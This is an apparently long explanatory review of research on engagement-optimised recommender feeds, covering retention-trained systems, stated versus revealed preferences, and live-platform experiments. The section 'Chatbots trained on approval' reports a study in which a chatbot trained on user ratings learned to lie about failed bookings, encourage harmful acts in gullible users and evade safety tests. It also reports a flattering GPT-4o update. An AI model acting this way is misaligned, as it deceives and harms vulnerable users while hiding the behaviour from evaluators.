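Platforms have used reinforcement learning in live recommenders for years. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a test on YouTube's home page. Most recommenders at the time predicted only the user's immediate response to each video. The researchers estimated each video's long-term value, which is the engagement it earned plus the engagement likely to follow. They then weighted each value by the chance that the user would choose that video, and added the results to get the value of the whole set on screen. They report that this produced significantly more engagement than considering only immediate responses. Their stated reasons for looking ahead were benign, such as finding out what a user is interested in.

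Kuaishou went further by training for the user's return. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe a system that the company has fully launched in its app. It aims to minimise this sum:

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

Each T is the time between the end of one visit and the start of the next. The team set γ at 0.95, which worked better than the other values they tried. At that value, a gap fourteen visits later counts about half as much as the next one. Comparing 0.95 with the 0.83 threshold in the commuter's example means little, because that threshold depends on the invented rewards and a step here is a whole visit.

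X's staff choose the weights in its scoring formula, but at Kuaishou a learned policy sets them for each request. The policy chooses eight weights, for predictions such as watch time, likes, follows and comments, and the app shows the six videos with the highest scores. In a live test, the policy's advantage over an older method of tuning the weights levelled off after about 100 days. By then, people were opening the app 0.45% more often, and it had 0.2% more daily users.

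Recent systems apply long-run rewards in more places, though not all of them use reinforcement learning.

- *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test with 40 million users of a video streaming platform. A policy trained on whole sessions produced 8.85% more watches than one that chose each item for its immediate reward.
- *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a Kuaishou system that values the lasting relationship between a viewer and a creator. On the short-video feed it raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.
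- *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) covers a two-month test at Pinterest with about 12 million users in each group. A model trained to predict whether people would return to images they had saved raised clicks on such return visits by about 1%.
- *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes tests on Pinterest's home feed that lasted three to four weeks and raised both immediate and longer-run engagement.

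Developers of generative recommenders are also moving toward training for long-run engagement. In the part of Kuaishou's main feed that *SWIM* (2026) describes, one model composes about 70 alternative lists from 60 videos and a second model picks one. In a week-long test, a new version of the second model, trained on what happens over a session, raised time in the app by 0.351% and a seven-day measure of continued use by 0.048%. For Kuaishou's video search, *SaFRO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to combine the ranking signals, and its developers built a simulator that predicts whether each user will return the next day.

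No published study appears to show a deployed recommender shifting its users' tastes by planning. The evidence doesn't rule it out, because these tests measured viewing, visits and retention. Cai and colleagues, for instance, report no measure of whether people's interests changed. A rise in visits could mean that the videos matched people's interests better or that those interests had shifted toward the videos.

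Practical limits make it doubtful that current systems plan the way the simulated ones did. Kuaishou's retention policy chooses eight weights, so it can favour videos that people tend to finish or comment on, but it can't directly choose a run of posts about one subject. Many systems also learn from records that an earlier version produced, and *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes one that cannot experiment on users while it trains. Such a system could learn that five dull posts lead to a new taste that increases engagement only if the earlier version had already shown enough people five dull posts in a row.

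Old records also need a correction, because they over-represent what the old system tended to show. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this with ten items, of which the old system mostly showed the worst. The new system finds the best with a correction but settles on items in the middle without one. The usual correction weights each record by the new system's probability of making the same choice divided by the old system's, and these ratios multiply over several steps. If each choice is 1.5 times as likely under the new system, one choice gives a weight of 1.5, five give about 7.6, and twenty give about 3,300. A few unusual histories can then dominate the estimate, which makes long plans hard to learn reliably.

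Retention training could change people in a simpler way, through habit. *Digital Addiction* found that using an app today leads people to use it more later. A system rewarded for getting users to return soon is rewarded for strengthening that habit, which doesn't require a clever sequence of posts.

*PrefRec* explicitly rewards a recommender for changing users' behaviour. A "teacher", either a person or a program, compares two records of users' behaviour and prefers the one in which somebody goes from low to high activity. The recommender learns from a reward model trained on those judgements. Xue and colleagues take growing activity as a sign that the user is satisfied. It may be, but in the two-self model activity also rises when content merely becomes harder to stop consuming.

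### Chatbots trained on approval

The closest experimental evidence comes from language models, which companies can train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process, much as a platform retrains a recommender.

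The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, users who heard about the error tended to give bad ratings, and they could not see the tool, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

Most people would not reward a therapist for harmful encouragement, so the researchers reran the therapy conversations with only 2% of users rating it highly. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The trained model gave them harmful replies and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The model learned similar targeting when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so it could learn from other cues.

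Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect much of this behaviour, and showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one that targeted 2% of users. Adding safety examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Removing training conversations that another model judged harmful worked better, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying about the booking to a subtler tactic, talking people out of travelling.

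A milder case reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said several changes had combined to cause the behaviour, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. A small trial before the release had suggested that users liked the new version, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

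In both cases, as in feeds, the reward came from the person the system was influencing, which is the similarity that matters most for the 2018 conjecture. Feeds can also target people, for example with contextual bandits, and a platform that looked only at averages could miss harm to a small group. If harmful recommendations rose from none to 90% of what 2% of users saw, they would make up only 1.8% of all recommendations, assuming everyone used the feed equally.

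In other respects, chatbots are a poor model of feeds. A chatbot can write whatever earns approval, including a lie about a booking, while most feeds can only select from what other people have posted. A thumbs-up is also a more deliberate judgement than a pause over a video. That might make it a safer reward, though the therapy users show that people can approve of what harms them. The experiment also used simulated users, and the researchers say some of them responded unrealistically.

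Neither case shows long-range planning. The main experiments by Williams and colleagues used conversations with only one or two steps. In the task closest to the commuter's example, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and then rated the chatbot more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Harmful behaviour did not clearly increase when the researchers extended the horizon to as many as ten steps. They attribute this to unstable training and predict, but do not show, that better methods will make manipulation more effective.

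## Do engagement-ranked feeds show people what they say they want?

A platform that trains its recommender for return visits learns whether people come back, but not whether they are glad they saw the posts. Researchers can study this by comparing the posts a platform selected for someone with that person's answers about what they want or value. If engagement is a good guide to stated preferences, an engagement-ranked feed should match those answers clearly better than a feed that puts the newest posts first.

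### Twitter's selection, rated by its users

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through a website that pays people for online tasks. For each person, a browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

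Comparing the algorithm's feed with the chronological one accounts for people's own choices about whom to follow. Someone who follows angry commentators will find anger in both feeds, so a difference between the two comes from the ranking. The table shows how far the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores varied in the chronological feed.

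| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 SD each), and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD). Anger appeared in 62% of the political tweets the algorithm chose and in 52% of those in the chronological feed.

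People wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, but they rated its selection as a whole slightly higher. Its non-political tweets were therefore probably rated higher than the chronological feed's, although a different mix of topics in the two feeds could also have contributed. Readers felt angrier with the algorithm's tweets, but also a little happier.

Even overall, the algorithm hardly improved users' ratings in this study. Yet in Twitter's internal experiments, it had increased the time people spent on the platform, as engagement ranking usually does. One would expect this if people have conflicting preferences and the algorithm learns mostly from the impulsive ones.

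The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also judged every tweet, whereas someone scrolling would skip many. The algorithm also had some influence on the chronological feed, since people tend to follow accounts it has shown them and may write what it promotes. Both effects would make the two feeds more alike, so the comparison may understate the algorithm's influence over time.

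### Sorting the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then made a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets than Twitter's selection.

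Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. Twitter's algorithm had shown people more of these tweets than the chronological feed did (16% of political tweets, compared with 11%), and people asked for fewer. A feed that follows stated preferences may therefore be calmer largely because it shows people less that they disagree with.

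Changing how ties were broken seemed to avoid this problem. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they instead favoured tweets that were less hostile towards the other party, hostile content fell sharply and people did not see more from their own side.

The pool of tweets was very small, and the algorithm had picked about half of it, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. The researchers sorted tweets by answers that people had given, whereas a platform would have to predict the answers for posts that nobody has rated. The preference for agreeable content may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group.

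### The values that X promotes

People may also want a feed to reflect what they care about in life. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, using quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature. A browser extension collected their For You and Following feeds, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed.

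The researchers then used posts from the accounts each person followed to estimate which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed. X's ranking favoured posts about obeying rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition, and made posts about caring, being dependable and protecting nature less likely to appear.

The researchers used a rank correlation to compare these results with people's own values. It is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, at 0.30, with no difference between the parties. The correlation was −0.15 for the values that the ranking promoted, so X tended to favour values that people cared less about.

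| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values promoted by the ranking | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, when the researchers repeated the study | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

These correlations are weak, and for Republicans the sign changed when the researchers repeated the study. A more secure finding is that X's ranking suited Democrats' values less well than Republicans'. The comparison appears to use a single estimate, for the whole sample, of which values the ranking promotes. If so, the gap could arise even if X promoted the same kinds of post to everyone, because Democrats and Republicans care about different things.

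People may also want to see posts that clash with their values. Someone who ranks security near the bottom of her values may still want to know about a burglary in her street.

### What replies teach the ranking

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause much of the mismatch. As the table shows, people tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, but their replies showed no such tendency, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that conflicted with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies that the extension recorded over 24 hours, but under the weights that Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

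If replies typically make up 6.8% of these three actions, a rough calculation suggests that they would have supplied between half and two-thirds of the total weight in 2023, depending on how the rest divided between likes and reposts. Under the August 2026 weights, the range would be 27% to 42%. A user who stops to argue with a post could therefore be shown more posts that she wants to argue with, reply to those too, and start the kind of positive feedback loop that Burr and colleagues described.

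The direct evidence is thin. The extension recorded 961 actions by 149 people, so 6.8% is about 65 replies. Nobody outside X knows which weights it was using in autumn 2024. The study is also observational, meaning the researchers didn't change anyone's feed, so they can't rule out other explanations. Epstein told 404 Media that X might simply have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might react differently to posts they dislike.

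Accounts for general readers overstate the evidence. In an article that Stuff republished, the researchers call the weight on replies "the smoking gun", but in the journal they write that future work must test the mechanism causally. According to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable. The recorded actions don't support this, because likes and reposts made up more than 90% of them and mostly went to posts that fitted people's values.

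X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded in a post in August 2026. Bier agreed that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger to get a reaction), and said the company had known this. But he said this was no longer true because X had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost" for posts by friends the previous month, which he said had reduced ragebait about tenfold.

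Bier published no data to support that figure. The size of the boost is also unclear, since the August code quadruples the weight of a reply, from 5 to 20, when two people follow each other. Bier's figure would match the code if Bier meant 15 extra points. Still, an admission from somebody who ran the product is better evidence than 65 recorded replies that angry replies shaped the feed.

### What happens when hostile posts disappear

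Ratings can show that people object to hostile posts, but not whether such posts keep people on a platform. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) by hiding hostile posts. In the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube installed a browser extension on their computers. For a randomly chosen group of these users, the extension hid posts and comments that at least three in ten people would probably call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. Over six weeks, it hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies that would have reached this group.

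An index of engagement fell by 0.054 SD, a small effect. People spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a 9% drop, and 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. They also became 30% less toxic themselves on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

People used the platforms less when the posts were hidden, which on a revealed-preference view means that hiding them made people worse off. The researchers checked this in a separate experiment with 4,120 people, some of whom saw more toxic posts than others. Those who saw more were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers then asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in future. They seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one. They wanted no more for a post with swearing than for a milder version, and they found the one with swearing more entertaining.

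So the hateful post may have been compelling but unwelcome, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. The swearing seems to have been both compelling and welcome. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues wrote in their 2025 abstract that engagement and welfare are not necessarily aligned, but they left this out of the abstract when they revised the paper in May 2026.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two larger experiments on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. One reduced views of offensive comments by 12%, and the other reduced views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither produced a detectable change in how often people visited, how much they viewed or what they posted.

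The results may differ because Nextdoor had less hostile content to remove. In the first trial, members had been viewing about 330 comments a month, of which only about two had been reported as hurtful or harmful. The second trial hid only posts and comments with a toxicity score of at least 0.7, whereas the browser extension used a cut-off of 0.3. Nextdoor's members also use their real names and talk to people who live nearby. Hostile posts may hold people's attention on some platforms but have no noticeable effect on others.

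Mark Zuckerberg described a similar pattern on Facebook in a 2018 note cited by Grüning and Katsaros. He observed that engagement with a post rises, on average, as it gets closer to breaking the platform's rules, even when people say afterwards that they disliked the post.

Hiding toxic posts may make people feel worse. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) studied 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit and hid toxic posts from some of them for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD in this group, and loneliness rose by more. Hiding random non-toxic posts had no such effect. The researchers suggest that hostile posts often come from friends or political allies, so hiding them cuts people off from what their circle is talking about. This is a single study of modest size, but it is some evidence that hostile posts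 can have value to the people who see them.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Researchers outside a platform usually have to work around its algorithm, but Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets anyone build a feed. A team led by William Brady at Northwestern University built three feeds and randomly assigned each of 2,000 American users to one of them for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest posts first. The third, which the team calls "diversified extremity", reduced the prominence of extreme users who post often.

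According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed contained more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed, by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the higher figure probably refers to outrage. People with the engagement feed also came to believe their network was more hostile to the other party.

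After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. This is useful evidence because they were judging a service they had used for weeks rather than separate posts. But the researchers built the engagement feed to imitate those on large platforms, which have far more data and may be better at finding things people enjoy. Bluesky's users also lean left.

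The two sources differ on how the diversified feed worked. Northwestern University says it made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, while Kellogg Insight reports that it did not assess content and only reduced the prominence of the loudest accounts. If the feed did screen for toxicity, its design would explain why people saw less of it.

Hardly anyone in the experiment engaged with toxic posts, and the engagement feed did not lead people to engage with them more. According to Brady, a small minority writes and reacts to most of the extreme content, and an algorithm that counts those reactions then spreads it to everyone else. Epstein and colleagues found a similar difference on X, where the posts with the most likes and reposts overall fitted participants' values less well than the posts participants had liked or reposted themselves. A user's feed can therefore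 fill up with unwanted posts even if that user never engages with them. The commuter's case is different because her own clicks led the app to show her more clips.

### News quality and who gets it

Engagement ranking also affects people differently depending on what they already respond to. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, studied Reddit's largest politics community, where members share and comment on news articles. He used Reddit's published code to reconstruct each post's score, then compared posts just before and just after one overtook another. Moving from second place to first increased the number of comments a post received by 43.6%.

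Moehring used this result in a model of who comments on what and simulated a feed that maximised each user's comments. People who usually commented on articles from credible publishers continued to do so, while people who usually commented on articles from less credible publishers saw even more of them. A ranking that also rewarded credibility raised the share of the average user's comments that were on articles from credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points and reduced total comments by 2.0%.

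The study simulated the Reddit feed and did not ask readers what they wanted. Credibility matters to advertisers and policymakers, but some readers may be content with the less credible publishers.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), an experiment on an Indian platform, also found that personalisation affects people differently. It replaced some users' personalised posts with random ones. On average, these users saw and shared fewer toxic posts, though they also used the platform less. But the personalised feed, which learned from users' behaviour, had been limiting toxic posts for those who previously saw the fewest. With random posts, this group saw 13 toxic posts on average, compared with 10 for similar people who kept the personalised feed.

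Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24, all of whom said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources in a mock feed. The participants blamed the difference on algorithms that put engagement first. They then arranged a feed for an imaginary person and judged it more satisfying than one that maximised engagement. They favoured accuracy and diversity but also kept some posts that were entertaining or relevant to that person.

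The researchers excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so the interviews can't show how common the mismatch is. They excluded only four people for this reason, compared with 34 who showed a mismatch, but these were paid volunteers from one website. The researchers had participants design for somebody else to stop them from trying to look good, but this may also have led them to make more high-minded choices than they would have made for themselves.

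### How far to trust the answers

These studies measure what people want in different ways. Milli and colleagues asked about individual tweets, Epstein and colleagues about values in life, and Brady's team about enjoyment of a whole platform. A person's answers can differ. The commuter might enjoy the news app, care deeply about honesty in politics and still not want another clip of a politician walking out.

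Answers about a single post are also hard to interpret, because a "no" to more tweets like this one could mean that the reader disliked the tone, disagreed with the author or had read enough about the subject. Comparing two feeds doesn't remove the bias towards answers that make people look good, because the algorithm's feed contained more angry tweets, which people might be embarrassed to admit they want. This bias could explain some of the 0.18 SD gap for political tweets.

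Embarrassment is a weaker explanation for the other results that support the same conclusion. People on Bluesky reported how much they enjoyed the platform, and had no obvious reason to overstate their enjoyment of the diversified feed. In the experiment on toxic posts, people named a price for reading more. Platforms have also found that survey answers can help predict behaviour. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using answers about individual posts in ranking can improve user retention.

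The studies suggest that engagement ranking matches people's wishes best when they like and repost things, and worst when political hostility provokes them to reply. The size of the mismatch is uncertain. Most of the evidence comes from American users of text-based platforms, so it is of little use for judging short videos.

Even if people answered honestly, their answers would not settle what a feed should show. People asked for fewer tweets from their political opponents, but seeing fewer may leave them worse informed. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers nevertheless propose ranking feeds by users' values. Epstein warns that such feeds could do little more than echo people's tastes.

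## Does the loop run on real platforms?

To find out whether a feed and its user's wishes change each other over time, researchers need to alter a live feed, let the system keep learning, and follow people for weeks. Comparing the two at one moment can't show this. Luo and colleagues had data from such an experiment, which a Chinese short-video platform ran as part of a campaign to encourage people to go to bed.

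### One reminder to go to sleep

The platform has more than 400 million daily users. A typical user is shown about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips for the platform in spring 2022, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep.

From 29 April to 6 May, the platform raised the ranking scores of these clips for a random 10% of its registered users. It did so only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped once a user had received a reminder, so nobody got more than one boosted showing. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 control users, whose ranking was not altered.

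About 18.5% of treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of control users. The campaign backfired, with treated users spending 14.75% more time on the app at night that week than control users, and 2.18% more time overall. These averages include the many treated users who never received a reminder. If the whole night-time difference came from the additional users who received one, a single short clip raised their night use by about 93%, which is surprisingly large.

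The difference shrank after the campaign, but at night it was still there two months later.

| Week | Night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (campaign) | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 | +3.6% | no clear difference |

The first row differs slightly from the figures above because these estimates use weekly rather than daily data. The effect on night use was clear in every week, but the effect on total use was barely distinguishable from chance after the campaign ended and had faded by week 7.

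Several placebo tests, which look for effects where there should be none, support the conclusion that the reminders caused the increase. Among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week, and so could not receive a boosted reminder, treated and control users spent the same amount of time on the app. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted ranking doesn't control, also did not change. The first video of each session was almost never a reminder, and it showed no systematic change on the first day.

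The reminder may have worked for people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign. In this group, treated users spent about 2% less time on the app at night than control users, though the difference could be due to chance.

### What the system may have learned

Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting increase to the system's learning. They suggest that it had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and, like the news app that dropped its summary after ten showings, had shown them too little celebrity content to correct the error until the campaign forced it to explore.

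In their model, a platform changes its recommendations only when new evidence moves its estimate of a user's interest by more than some threshold, because every change has a cost. On average, the new estimate is:

new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × true interest

Here ω is the weight of the new evidence, between 0 and 1. Suppose celebrity content would ideally fill 0.6 of a user's feed, the system's estimate is 0.2, and the threshold is 0.1. If routine data have a weight of 0.1, the estimate moves to 0.24 and the platform changes nothing. If the campaign raises the weight to 0.5, the estimate moves to 0.4 and the feed changes.

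Treated users' feeds did change. The table compares them with control users' feeds in the eight weeks after the campaign.

| Category | Share of recommendations | Number recommended | Conversion rate | Number played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | +3.9% | +6.8% | +1.4% | +8.8% |
| Celebrity entertainment | +0.6% | +2.1% | +0.8% | +3.3% |
| Current affairs | −1.3% | +0.9% | no clear change | +0.8% |
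| Books | −2.4% | −0.8% | +0.6% | −0.6% |

These are relative changes, and most are small. Games, for example, rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%. Current affairs made up a smaller share of recommendations, but treated users still received slightly more current affairs videos than control users because they spent more time on the app and received more of almost everything.

The conversion rate is the share of recommended videos that people play, so:

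videos played = videos recommended × conversion rate

If the app recommends 50 game videos and a user plays 10, the conversion rate is 20%. Luo and colleagues separate recommendations from the conversion rate to distinguish the part of the change due to the system, which chooses what to recommend, from the part due to users, who choose what to play. Multiplying the percentages in the table gives only approximate results, because each is an average over many users.

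Luo and colleagues needed the split to test a rival explanation, that the clips worked as advertisements. A friendly message from an actor might make people want more entertainment of that kind, in which case the change began with the users. They reasoned that an advertisement for celebrities should raise conversion rates most in related categories, those that had often appeared in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content. Recommendations did rise most in those categories, but conversion rates rose in almost every category, related or not. They take this as a sign that the system had also become better at picking videos within each category.

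This counts against the advertising explanation but doesn't rule it out. If the clips had changed people's tastes, users would have started watching different videos. An ordinary recommender would then have shifted its recommendations towards related categories, even though it had made no earlier mistake. The split shows where the change appeared, but it is weaker evidence of where the change began.

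For further evidence that the system was learning, Luo and colleagues looked at users whose feeds had contained a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system should have had the most left to learn about them. The share of celebrity content rose most in this group, by up to 1.7%, but the differences between groups were too uncertain to be strong evidence.

Habit, which *Digital Addiction* measured, could also explain part of the result, since someone kept awake by the clip one night might stay up again the next. Luo and colleagues answer that a habit would repeat old viewing patterns, whereas the mix of videos changed across 38 categories. But the system scores videos partly by time of day. People who moved some of their viewing to 3 a.m. could therefore have received a different mix, and skipped fewer videos, even if the system had learned nothing new about their tastes. Comparing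 treated and control users' feeds at the same hour would help test this.

The two groups also shared one recommender system. Anything it learned about users in general could have changed control users' feeds too, so the comparison may understate the campaign's effect. For the same reason, the difference between the groups must come mainly from what the system learned about individual users, based on at most one boosted showing per user and whatever that user watched afterwards.

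Even with these doubts, the experiment is the best evidence so far that a brief change to a live feed can, for weeks afterward, affect both what people do and what the system shows them. But the effect on night use fell by about three-quarters over eight weeks, which suggests that the loop prolongs the change without making it grow.

### Better matches, or stronger pull?

Suppose the system did learn from the reminders. Luo and colleagues conclude that it corrected an error and gave people videos that suited them better. Their model assumes this conclusion. In the model, people watch more only because the feed is closer to their true interests, so any lasting increase in viewing counts as a better match.

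The same data also fit a system that learned what people could not resist. A user about to go to sleep might see a famous face, keep scrolling, and give the system new evidence about what holds her attention at 2 a.m. Recommended videos, conversion rates and hours of use would all rise then too. In the two-self model, the campaign could have raised either the user's lasting interest in the feed or the feed's moreishness, either of which would make sessions longer.

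Two facts make the less flattering reading plausible. The lasting increase was concentrated between 1 and 5 a.m., when many people would probably rather be asleep, and the platform had started the campaign because it considered late-night use unhealthy. Some of the night-time viewers may work late shifts, though. The gain in games and loss in books is weaker evidence, because plenty of people would endorse an interest in games.

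Telling the two readings apart would require measuring what users endorse. In the weeks after the campaign, the platform could have asked randomly chosen treated and control users, during the day, whether they were glad to have watched particular videos the night before. It could also have offered both groups a night-time limit that they had to set before the evening. If the matches had improved, treated users should have rated their videos higher than control users did and been no more likely to choose the limit. If the videos had instead become more compelling, treated users should have watched more without rating the videos any higher, and more of them should have chosen the limit.

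A different test would show whether the system's learning played any part. The platform could have excluded the campaign week's data from training for a random half of the treated users. If night use had stayed as high in that half as in the other, the lasting change would have been in the users rather than the system.

### Where recommendations lead

If the loop ran strongly on most platforms, feeds should take people further and further from where they started. Most research on this question has measured political extremity, which is easier to score than how compelling a video is.

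When a bot follows YouTube's recommendations to partisan videos, the recommendations may not be to blame, because the person it imitates might have watched equally partisan videos without them. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared bots that followed recommendations with bots that repeated real people's choices. The experiment used the viewing histories of 125 people, most of whom watched far-right news. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos from it. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had actually chosen, while the other three each chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top video in the sidebar.

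On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that followed the person. The gap was widest for the people who watched the most far-right content, and it stayed constant over the 60 videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lingered on the home page, especially for bots with a longer far-right history.

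These results count against the idea that YouTube's recommendations pushed people towards extremes after the company changed its algorithm in 2019. They are less informative about the whole loop, because the real histories already reflected years of recommendations and a bot has no tastes that could change. The bots also chose videos by rule, whereas a person picks whatever tempts her, and her choices then train the system.

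A feed can also become more compelling while it becomes less political. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) started from short videos about the South China Sea or Taiwan's election and found that the recommendations moved away from these topics almost immediately, however long the simulated viewer watched. If popular entertainment replaces them, as other audits have reported, the feed looks moderate on a scale of extremity but may still be moving towards whatever holds attention.

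Whether TikTok shows people more of what they engage with seems to depend on the subject. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 simulated accounts for 10 to 16 days. A language model judged which videos matched each account's assigned interest, and the account watched those in full, liked them and bookmarked them. TikTok responded strongly to an interest in cooking or American politics, but steered accounts away from polarising videos about vaccines and climate change.

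The accounts interested in American politics gradually received more left-leaning videos, but *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* had found a skew towards Republican ones. A fixed tendency to favour one side doesn't easily explain both findings. Pecher's accounts explicitly liked videos that matched their interests, so the audit mostly tested how TikTok responds to requests. It can't show what happens to someone who just doesn't scroll past a video.

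Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube to test whether recommendations change opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants. In three of them, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others the four were evenly divided. In the fourth experiment, people watched a series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

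The slanted recommendations affected which videos people chose and how long they stayed on the site, but barely changed their attitudes. That is good evidence against rapid mass radicalisation. But sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the study doesn't show what months of such recommendations would do.

### Turning the algorithm off

The largest tests on real platforms took place during the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Meta to change what consenting users saw. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) replaced the usual ranked feed with a chronological one for some users of Facebook and Instagram.

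With the change, people saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil language on Facebook. They also spent substantially less time on the platforms. Yet the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation over a period of up to three months.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a second experiment in the same project. For 23,377 Facebook users, the researchers cut content from sources that shared the user's political leaning by about a third. These users then saw more from the other side and less uncivil language. Their attitudes did not change on any of eight measures, including belief in false claims and dislike of the other party.

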